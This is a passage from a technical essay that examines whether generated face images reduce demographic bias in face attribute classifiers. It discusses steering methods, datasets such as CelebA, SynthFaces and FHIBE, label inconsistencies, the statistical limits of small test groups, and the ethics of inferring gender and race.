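The measure of success was total variation, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is the share of faces that would have to change groups to match the target. It fell from 0.56 to 0.028 when a diffusion model trained on FFHQ was steered toward an even mix of four racial groups. The starting value implies that about 81% of the faces were in one group, which combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces. For three age groups, total variation fell from 0.21 to 0.023. The FID improved slightly in both cases. An older method of steering batches only reduced total variation to 0.37 for race, and it doubled the FID. Balancing age, gender and race together was harder, but total variation fell from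 0.566 to 0.112.

The same classifier guides the generation of faces and scores the results, so a change that alters the classifier's output without changing the intended attribute still counts as a success. The race labels came from another classifier, which adds a second source of error. In the published examples, the method changes age by altering wrinkles and face shape, so some of the generated older faces may be younger faces with wrinkles. By the paper's formula, the method needs roughly 30 to 40 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

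Pal and colleagues use a simpler correction. They sort half-finished images into clusters, which should correspond to groups such as women and men, and generate equal numbers from each. On FFHQ this overcorrected, and the model went from generating too many women to generating more men than women.

### Prompts that produce the wrong image

A developer can name the missing group in a prompt to a text-to-image model, but the model may not generate it. Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for waterbirds on land. More than half of the example pictures contained water, even though the negative prompt included "water".

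Suppose a developer requests 1,000 pictures of waterbirds on water and 1,000 of waterbirds on land, but half of the land pictures contain water. Then 75% of the waterbirds appear with water, and a classifier trained on this set, which was meant to be balanced, still learns to associate waterbirds with water. The labels are correct, since every picture shows a waterbird.

The failure with girls on UTKFace, described earlier, was worse because gender was the target attribute, so any boys that passed the filter entered the training set labelled "female". Boys appeared among the images even though Basu and colleagues emphasised "female" in the prompt with double brackets and put "male" in the negative prompt. Grey images also appeared, even though the negative prompt excluded greyscale.

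Their filter was poorly suited to catching these mistakes. There were too few photographs of girls to compute an average for comparison, so it compared images only with the text description, and a picture of a girl in the wrong style scores well on that measure. The filter also keeps the best 75% of each group, however good or bad the images are. If 40% of the images were wrong, at least a fifth of those it kept would be wrong, even with perfect ranking.

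Fine-tuning a generator on real photographs of a group can make its images of that group look right, but the groups that most need this have the fewest photographs. Using a generator fine-tuned on another group brings in that group's features. Basu and colleagues noticed this with DreamBooth, which ties a made-up word to the photographs used for fine-tuning. The generator depicted the missing group more accurately when they left that word out of the prompt.

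### Equal numbers of similar faces

A set of generated faces can have the right number in every group and still show little variety. Karpukhin and colleagues found that prompting Flux.2 for faces from each group can make the group sizes more even but the faces more alike.

Their measure of evenness, the KL divergence, has a maximum of about 1.6 for FairFace's nine age groups, seven racial groups and two genders, reached when every face has the same labels. The generic prompt scored 0.891, more than half the maximum. The balanced prompts scored 0.101, which with only two groups would correspond to a split of 72 to 28. But because the measure is calculated only from the labels, 126 faces, one for each combination of labels, would get a perfect score of zero even if the developer copied each of them a thousand times.

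Their measure of variety, the average distance from each face to its closest match, would detect those copies. ArcFace, a face recognition network, turns each face into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow of length 1. The distance between two faces is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their arrows. Flux.2 faces made with the balanced prompts have an average distance of 0.201, which means a similarity (cos θ) of about 0.80. When Karpukhin and colleagues prepared real faces to train their model, they removed duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.4. By that standard, a typical face in the Flux.2 set is a duplicate of another one.

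#### How SynthFaces was built

Karpukhin and colleagues built their own dataset, SynthFaces, in five steps:

1. ArcFace converts about 50,000 real faces into arrows, which are points on a high-dimensional sphere, and a classifier trained on FairFace labels each face with an age, race and gender.
2. A small network learns to move random points on the sphere to positions that real faces could occupy, given the three labels. It produced 28,000 new identities, spread evenly over the labels.
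3. Arc2Face, an image generator, draws a face for each point.
4. Filters remove heavily stylised, colourless or garish images, then those that several vision-language models judge to be flawed or mislabelled, and finally faces that look too much alike. About 15,000 people remain.
5. Other generators place each person in about ten scenes, which gives 150,000 images.

The scene descriptions in step 5 depend on a person's age and gender but not on race, to avoid tying racial groups to particular settings.

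A table in the paper's appendix lists average distances of 0.295 for the filtered identities and 0.305 for the real training faces, which seems to contradict the average distance of 0.751 that Karpukhin and colleagues report for this method. The table's figures are more likely similarities. If they were distances, the real faces could not average 0.305 after every pair with a similarity above 0.4 was removed, and removing look-alikes should not have lowered the average for the generated faces from 0.355 to 0.295. If they are similarities, the distances are 0.705 and 0.695, and the generated people differ from one another about as much as the real ones do.

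The look-alikes were concentrated in combinations of labels that were rare in the training data. The model could generate any number of identities for those groups, but the faces resembled one another more. Removing the look-alikes, along with the flawed and mislabelled images, made the groups less even. The divergence for age rose from 0.0001 to 0.121, which for two groups would be a change from an even split to about 74 to 26. Race and gender stayed close to even, at 0.007 and 0.004. Generating extra faces for the depleted groups could restore their numbers, but more and more of those faces would be rejected if the model kept producing look-alikes.

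ArcFace distances are a limited measure of variety. Karpukhin and colleagues leave possible bias in face encoders such as ArcFace to future work. An encoder trained on few faces from one group may produce distances that understate how much those faces differ. Training also makes recognition networks less sensitive to things that change between photographs, such as hairstyle and lighting. Images of a thousand different men with the same haircut under the same studio light would score well on identity variety but would be poor training data for a hair-colour classifier.

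### Errors in labels and filters

Checks on generated faces usually rely on other classifiers, which can be least accurate on rare groups. Mekonnen's race classifier was 80% accurate on test photographs. Suppose it recognises 80% of Black faces and mislabels 2% of other faces as Black. From 10,000 random StyleGAN faces, of which 450 are Black, it would select 360 Black faces and 191 others, so about a third of its selection would be wrong. If steering first raises the Black share to 60%, it would select 480 Black faces and 8 others from every 1,000. Filtering therefore works much better after steering than alone.

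For other labels, such as smiling and open eyes, Mekonnen relabelled by hand the images on which the classifier had low confidence. This reduces the labelling work but misses errors made with high confidence. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man is not blond.

People's judgments of which faces look real can also be racially biased. Maluleke and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,700 pairs of real photographs, each with one White and one Black person, and asked which was more likely to be fake. The workers judged the White face more realistic 55.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, compared with the 50% expected if race had no influence. The photographs of Black people may have been lower quality, or the workers may have been less used to seeing Black faces. Either way, a developer who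 asks people to keep the most realistic faces will probably discard more Black ones, even if the generator renders both groups equally well.

The filters used for UTKFace and SynthFaces have opposite weaknesses. Keeping 75% of each group preserves the balance between groups but lets errors through when a group has many. Applying one standard to every image removes more errors but leaves fewer faces in the groups that the generator renders poorly. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by generating faces until every group has enough that pass the same standard. This works only if the check is equally reliable for every group, which someone has to verify by hand. A person who checks 200 randomly chosen images per group could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

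### When generated faces train the next model

Generated faces can end up in the training data of later generators and classifiers, either because developers add them or because new datasets collected from the web include them. Any skew in these faces can then grow with each round of generation and training.

The skew could grow quickly if each new model were trained only on the previous one's output. Perera and Patel found that their diffusion model raised the White share from 57.5% in the original photographs to 66% in the generated faces, which multiplies the odds of a White face by 1.44. If each later model shifted the odds by the same factor, the share would reach 74% after the second model, 80% after the third and 89% after the fifth. If the original photographs made up half of every training set, the share would instead level off at about 73%, still above the original 57.5%.

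This calculation is based on one measured step, and real generators may not repeat the same shift. Generators trained on balanced subsets of FFHQ erred in both directions, and the GANs that Maluleke and colleagues tested showed no measurable shift in race, so reusing their output once should change the proportions little. Truncation is more dangerous. If it removes every Black face from the first generator's output, a second generator trained only on that output has no Black faces to learn from, and reweighting the images cannot restore them.

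A classifier that labels generated faces can also pass its bias on to the next classifier trained on them. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues added random GAN faces to CelebA, labeled them with a classifier, and trained a new classifier on the result. The gap in miss rates between women and men grew.

Training a generator on generated faces does not always make bias worse. Karpukhin and colleagues used faces from their own pipeline to fine-tune an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that generates new pictures of a given person. On a test set balanced by age, race and gender, the average score for how closely each new picture resembled the original person rose from 68.6 to 71.3. Scores improved across age and racial groups and became more even. The added faces were balanced and filtered, and Stable Diffusion's own weights were unchanged, so this kind of reuse is much safer than training one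 generator after another on unfiltered output.

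## Whether the measured gains hold outside the benchmark

People use face attribute classifiers on photographs that no benchmark contains. A rise in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, UTKFace or BFFHQ predicts fewer errors on those photographs only if the test labels are correct, there are enough test images, and those images are similar enough to the new photographs.

### Unreliable labels

A professional labelling company supplied CelebA's labels, and nobody has published how its annotators worked. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through examples of 26 attributes before running their experiments. For straight hair, wavy hair, big lips, big nose, oval face and pale skin, they often disagreed with the labels and could not tell the positive examples from the negative ones. The annotators seem to have judged six other attributes differently for women and men: "young", "attractive", pointy nose,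 receding hairline, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. In the published examples, men labelled "young" look older than women without that label.

A classifier that agrees better with such labels is not necessarily better at judging faces. In one experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted separate latent directions for women and men, so that a woman who was young by the annotators' standard for women was paired with a man who was young by their standard for men. For the six attributes with a double standard, the gap in miss rates was 17.2 points, down from 21.4 with a single shared direction, and average precision stayed at 78.1. This is an improvement on the benchmark, but only because the classifier learned the double standard more faithfully. CAT's most striking result, for "big nose", also concerns an attribute with inconsistent labels.

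*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) measured the inconsistency in two ways. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph, perhaps with different brightness, and compared the original labels within each pair.

| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 images) | Contradictory labels (of 5,068 pairs) |
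|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 |
| Male | 23 | 12 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Young | 169 | 190 |
| Big nose | 286 | 343 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 |

Two people who labeled the 1,000 images by flipping coins would disagree on about 500, so the annotators agreed on pointy noses little more often than they would have by chance. *MAAD-Face* (2020), which also compared labels with human judgments, estimated the overall accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%.

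Blond hair is one of the more consistently labeled attributes, with contradictory labels in 2.2% of the pairs, about a twelfth of what random labels in the same proportions would produce. But even a low error rate can distort the measured accuracy for a small group. CelebA's test set has 7,535 photographs of men without the label "blond" and only 180 of men with it. If annotators mistakenly called 0.2% of the other men blond, about 15 of the 180 would not be blond, and a classifier that judged every face correctly would score only 92% on this group. GroupDRO's 88.9% may therefore be close to the highest score a correct classifier could get with these labels.

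Errors in the gender label could distort the result in the other direction. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "male" and judged 21 of the labels (4.2%) to be wrong. If this rate holds in the test set, and the women wrongly labelled "male" are blond as often as other women, then about 65 of the 180 "blond men" are women. A biased classifier easily recognises blond hair in women, so these errors may inflate the measured accuracy on blond men. The estimate of 65 could be well off because it depends on only 21 errors.

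### What 180 photographs can show

Even with perfect labels, 180 photographs give only a rough estimate of accuracy on blond men in general. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The cluster method that Basu and colleagues tested scored 84.1%, with a standard error of √(0.841 × 0.159/180), or 2.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true figure could plausibly be between 79% and 89%.

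Each photograph accounts for 0.56 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The next table converts some of the differences in Basu and colleagues' comparison into numbers of photographs.

| Comparison | Points | Photographs of blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters over ordinary training | 36.3 | 65 |
| Clusters over plain prompts | 7.7 | 14 |
| GroupDRO over clusters | 4.8 | 9 |
| Clusters over LoRA | 1.8 | 3 |
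| Clusters over SELF | 0.2 | less than 1 |

The gain over ordinary training is far too large to be luck, but the last two differences mean very little. GroupDRO's lead over clusters is harder to judge, because both classifiers were tested on the same photographs and the strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagreed. If GroupDRO alone was right on 19 photographs and the cluster method alone on 10, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about 14% of the time. If they disagreed on only nine and GroupDRO was right on all of them, the probability would be 0.4%. Basu and colleagues give only the totals, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

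The "±" figures in these papers don't resolve the question either. Basu and colleagues give 0.6 points for clusters and 0.0 for a single DreamBooth model per group, but these figures measure how much the score varied between three training runs with the same test photographs, not how much it would change with a different sample of blond men.

The standard error could be larger than 2.7 points because the 180 photographs may show far fewer than 180 men. If each man appeared six times and the classifier's errors on photographs of the same man had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 5 × 0.3), to 4.3 points. It could also be smaller, because blond men may no longer be the worst group after a correction for bias. Basu and colleagues don't name the worst group for each method. If it were blond women, of whom the test set has 2,480 photographs, the standard error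 would be only 0.7 points.

Small test groups also make it easy to mistake a lucky setting for a good one. Luo and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary classifier on 376, 564 or 752 generated images and got worst-group accuracies of 80.2%, 82.6% and 79.5%. They had chosen the 752-image setting before they saw these results, and the 564-image setting beats it by 3.1 points, or fewer than six blond men, so 79.5% is the fairer estimate of the method's accuracy. Their full method's lead of 1.6 points over clusters amounts to about three men. Confirming a difference that small would take about 3,800 blond men per method if each method had a separate test sample.

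BFFHQ has the same problem to a lesser degree. With 500 bias-conflicting test images, scores near 50% have a standard error of about 2.2 points. A2's 5.9-point gain is therefore borderline, while the 14.5-point gain from Diffusing DeBias is too large to be sampling error.

### Blond men with glasses

Worst-group accuracy puts all blond men in one group, regardless of how they differ. *BiasFlow (2026)* points out that a high score doesn't prove that a network has become insensitive to the bias attribute. A high score also doesn't show how the network will handle blond men who differ from those in the benchmark.

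*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this by rearranging CelebA so that blond men never wore glasses in the training set but always wore them in the test set. It left the other three groups unchanged. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split, while its average accuracy hardly changed (92.4% and 92.6%). The method with the highest worst-group accuracy on the usual split fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

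Glasses do not hide hair, so the networks must have learned something narrower than "blond hair on a man". Part of the explanation may be that the other men with glasses in the training set were nearly all not blond, so the networks could learn a new shortcut that linked glasses on a man to not being blond. The split removes every blond man with glasses, which is more extreme than anything a developer is likely to meet. But a group with so few photographs could plausibly have a smaller gap of this kind.

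Jo and colleagues reduced the damage by shifting the network's features for each photograph during training in the direction that raises the loss most, up to a distance of ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the photograph's group. With CelebA's usual group sizes, the limit for blond men is about seven times as large as for non-blond women. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the rearranged data to 72.1%, which is 18 points below its score on the usual split.

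They did not test generated faces, which could help or hurt. A text-to-image model can easily produce blond men with glasses, but only if someone asks for them or the prompts vary enough to include them by chance. A generator fine-tuned on blond men without glasses might leave the gap unchanged. Repeating the glasses test with generated faces would take little work, since it needs only a new split of CelebA.

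### Training on one collection and testing on another

A stricter test is to train a classifier on one collection of photographs and test it on another. Basu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used several collections, but they trained and tested each classifier on the same one. The closest Luo and colleagues came to a transfer test was an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs. The training pictures showed the animals with sofas, beds, benches and bikes, and the test pictures showed them only with shelves. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1%, so in this case generated images helped in a setting absent from the training set.

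For faces, the most useful evidence comes from Deviyani, who trained classifiers on UTKFace and tested them on two other collections, LFWA+ (news photographs) and CelebA. One version balanced the training set with geometric changes such as rotation. Another used StarGAN, a GAN that changes attributes of existing photographs. The table shows the accuracy for age in per cent, with "old" faces first and "young" faces second.

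| Training images | UTKFace | LFWA+ | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.4 / 98.1 | 40.0 / 99.0 | 15.2 / 97.8 |
| Balanced by geometric changes | 93.6 / 89.0 | 75.3 / 89.0 | 46.5 / 88.5 |
| Balanced with StarGAN faces | 80.1 / 97.5 | 57.7 / 94.2 | 71.5 / 77.4 |

Both kinds of balancing helped on all three collections, but the better method depended on the collection. Geometric changes gave the higher average on UTKFace and LFWA+, while StarGAN faces did on CelebA. A developer who chose a method by its UTKFace score would have picked the worse one for CelebA.

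It's also unclear how much the classifier learned about age. On CelebA, the StarGAN version recognised 56 points more of the old faces and 20 points fewer of the young ones. Some of this could come from answering "old" more often, which a developer can achieve without new images by lowering the score required for that answer. The two collections also define age differently. UTKFace records ages in years, which Deviyani used to make a "young" class that runs from birth to middle age. CelebA's "young" label records an impression of age, which Ramaswamy and colleagues found to depend on gender.

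A classifier can be almost equally accurate for men and women on one image collection and have a large gap on another. Deviyani's gender classifier trained with geometric changes to the images was right for 88.2% of men and 87.3% of women on UTKFace, a gap of 0.9 points. On CelebA it was right for 68.0% of men and 88.0% of women, a gap of 20 points. The version trained with StarGAN faces had a gap of 3.5 points on CelebA.

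In *FineFACE*, Manzoor and Rattani (2024) found something similar without adding any images. Their method combines simple features from a network's early layers, such as edges and contours, with more abstract ones from its late layers. They trained gender classifiers on FairFace and tested them on both FairFace and UTKFace.

| | Overall accuracy | Worst and best group by race and gender |
|---|---|---|
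| Ordinary training, FairFace | 93.2% | 82.4% and 98.1% |
| FineFACE, FairFace | 96.4% | 95.1% and 97.2% |
| Ordinary training, UTKFace | 81.9% | 65.7% and 95.1% |
| FineFACE, UTKFace | 88.5% | 79.7% and 95.1% |

Compared with ordinary training, FineFACE narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by about 14 points on both FairFace and UTKFace. However, the remaining gap was 2.1 points on FairFace and 15.4 on UTKFace. Manzoor and Rattani attribute the larger gap to UTKFace's poor-quality images, many of which show signs of ageing. A developer who reported only the FairFace result would have misled users about how evenly the classifier works.

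### When the test faces are generated too

Karpukhin and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on SynthFaces. Their test has the opposite problem, since it contains no real photographs. On the high-resolution scenes, fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 0.551 to 0.700 and cut the average disparity from 0.183 to 0.151. To compute the disparity, they measured accuracy on one attribute, such as age, separately for each value of another, such as race, and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. They then averaged these differences over all six ordered pairs of attributes.

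They tested each fine-tuned model on images from its own training domain, to avoid penalising it for an unfamiliar style, and ran the original LLaVA on the same images for comparison. This is a reasonable test of whether the model learned from its training set, but part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to the generator. If the generator gives nearly everyone over 60 grey hair, a model can learn to label grey-haired people as over 60 and do well on new faces from the same generator, then misjudge a real 65-year-old who dyes their hair. The labels also come from the pipeline that made the pictures, so a high score means that the model can recover the attributes the pipeline was set to produce.

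Image style can't explain all of the results. Karpukhin and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on close-up faces of generated identities from another source, Vec2Face, with the same image style and resolution. The model's accuracy fell from 0.645 to 0.559 and the disparity rose from 0.176 to 0.263, even though the test images came from the same domain as the training images. Training on images that resemble the test images therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, and the choice of people and labels seems to matter.

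For a different task, recognising whether two photographs show the same person, they did use real test photographs. They trained a network on about 500,000 generated images and compared it with two networks trained on other generated sets. The measure was

(miss rate for a group) / (miss rate for everyone),

where a miss means rejecting two photographs of the same person. For the worst-off racial group, the ratio averaged 1.10 over five benchmarks, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for the other two networks. Balanced generated faces can apparently make errors on real photographs more even. But the network had lower overall accuracy on these benchmarks, and the comparison included no network trained on real photographs. Neither result tells us whether the fine-tuned LLaVA would judge the age of a real person better than the original.

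### A test set with consent

Testing both versions of LLaVA on real photographs would settle this. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025, is a good candidate. It has about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from around 80 countries and areas. These people consented to this use, were paid, and stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so FHIBE avoids FFHQ's consent problem and doesn't rely on annotators to guess ages.

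A developer could run a classifier on FHIBE before and after adding generated faces and see whether the improvement on the original benchmark reappears. FHIBE is large enough to compare broad groups. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 1.2 points for each group.

FHIBE is much less useful for rare combinations of attributes. If 5% of 1,000 men were blond, the standard error for those 50 men would be about 5 points, nearly twice that of CelebA. Extra photographs of the same men would help only a little. FHIBE could confirm a gain of 36 points for blond men, but it couldn't distinguish the results of clusters from those of GroupDRO. People who agree to pose for a dataset may also look different from customers in front of a badly lit shop camera, so a company that checks ages would still need photographs taken with consent on its own cameras.

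### Whether to infer gender or race at all

Even if a gender classifier passed all these tests and was equally accurate for every group, people could still object that it assigns a gender to people who have not been asked. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that classifying people by gender, race or age can perpetuate harmful stereotypes, so they illustrate their method with glasses. They add that CelebA's label "Male" could refer to sex at birth, gender identity or outward expression, and that none of these is binary. More training images can't fix this problem, because both available labels are wrong for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

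Higher accuracy can also make a classifier more harmful. In the close-up version of their test, Karpukhin and colleagues raised LLaVA's accuracy for race by 23.3 points. If this gain carried over to real photographs, the model would be fairer in that it would make fewer mistakes, but it would also be more useful to anyone who wanted to sort people by race without their knowledge.

The usual reply is that these systems are already in use, so they should at least make fewer errors and spread them more evenly. This is convincing for age checks, because shops have to establish whether customers are old enough, and better software would wrongly reject fewer adults. The argument is much weaker for gender and race, because a company can often ask people or do without the information. More accurate advertising, for example, is a poor reason to guess someone's gender.

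The objection also applies less when gender is the bias attribute than when it is the target. Measuring whether a hair-colour classifier fails on blond men requires knowing which test photographs show men, but the classifier itself never has to output anyone's gender. People who consent to being in the test set can report their own gender.
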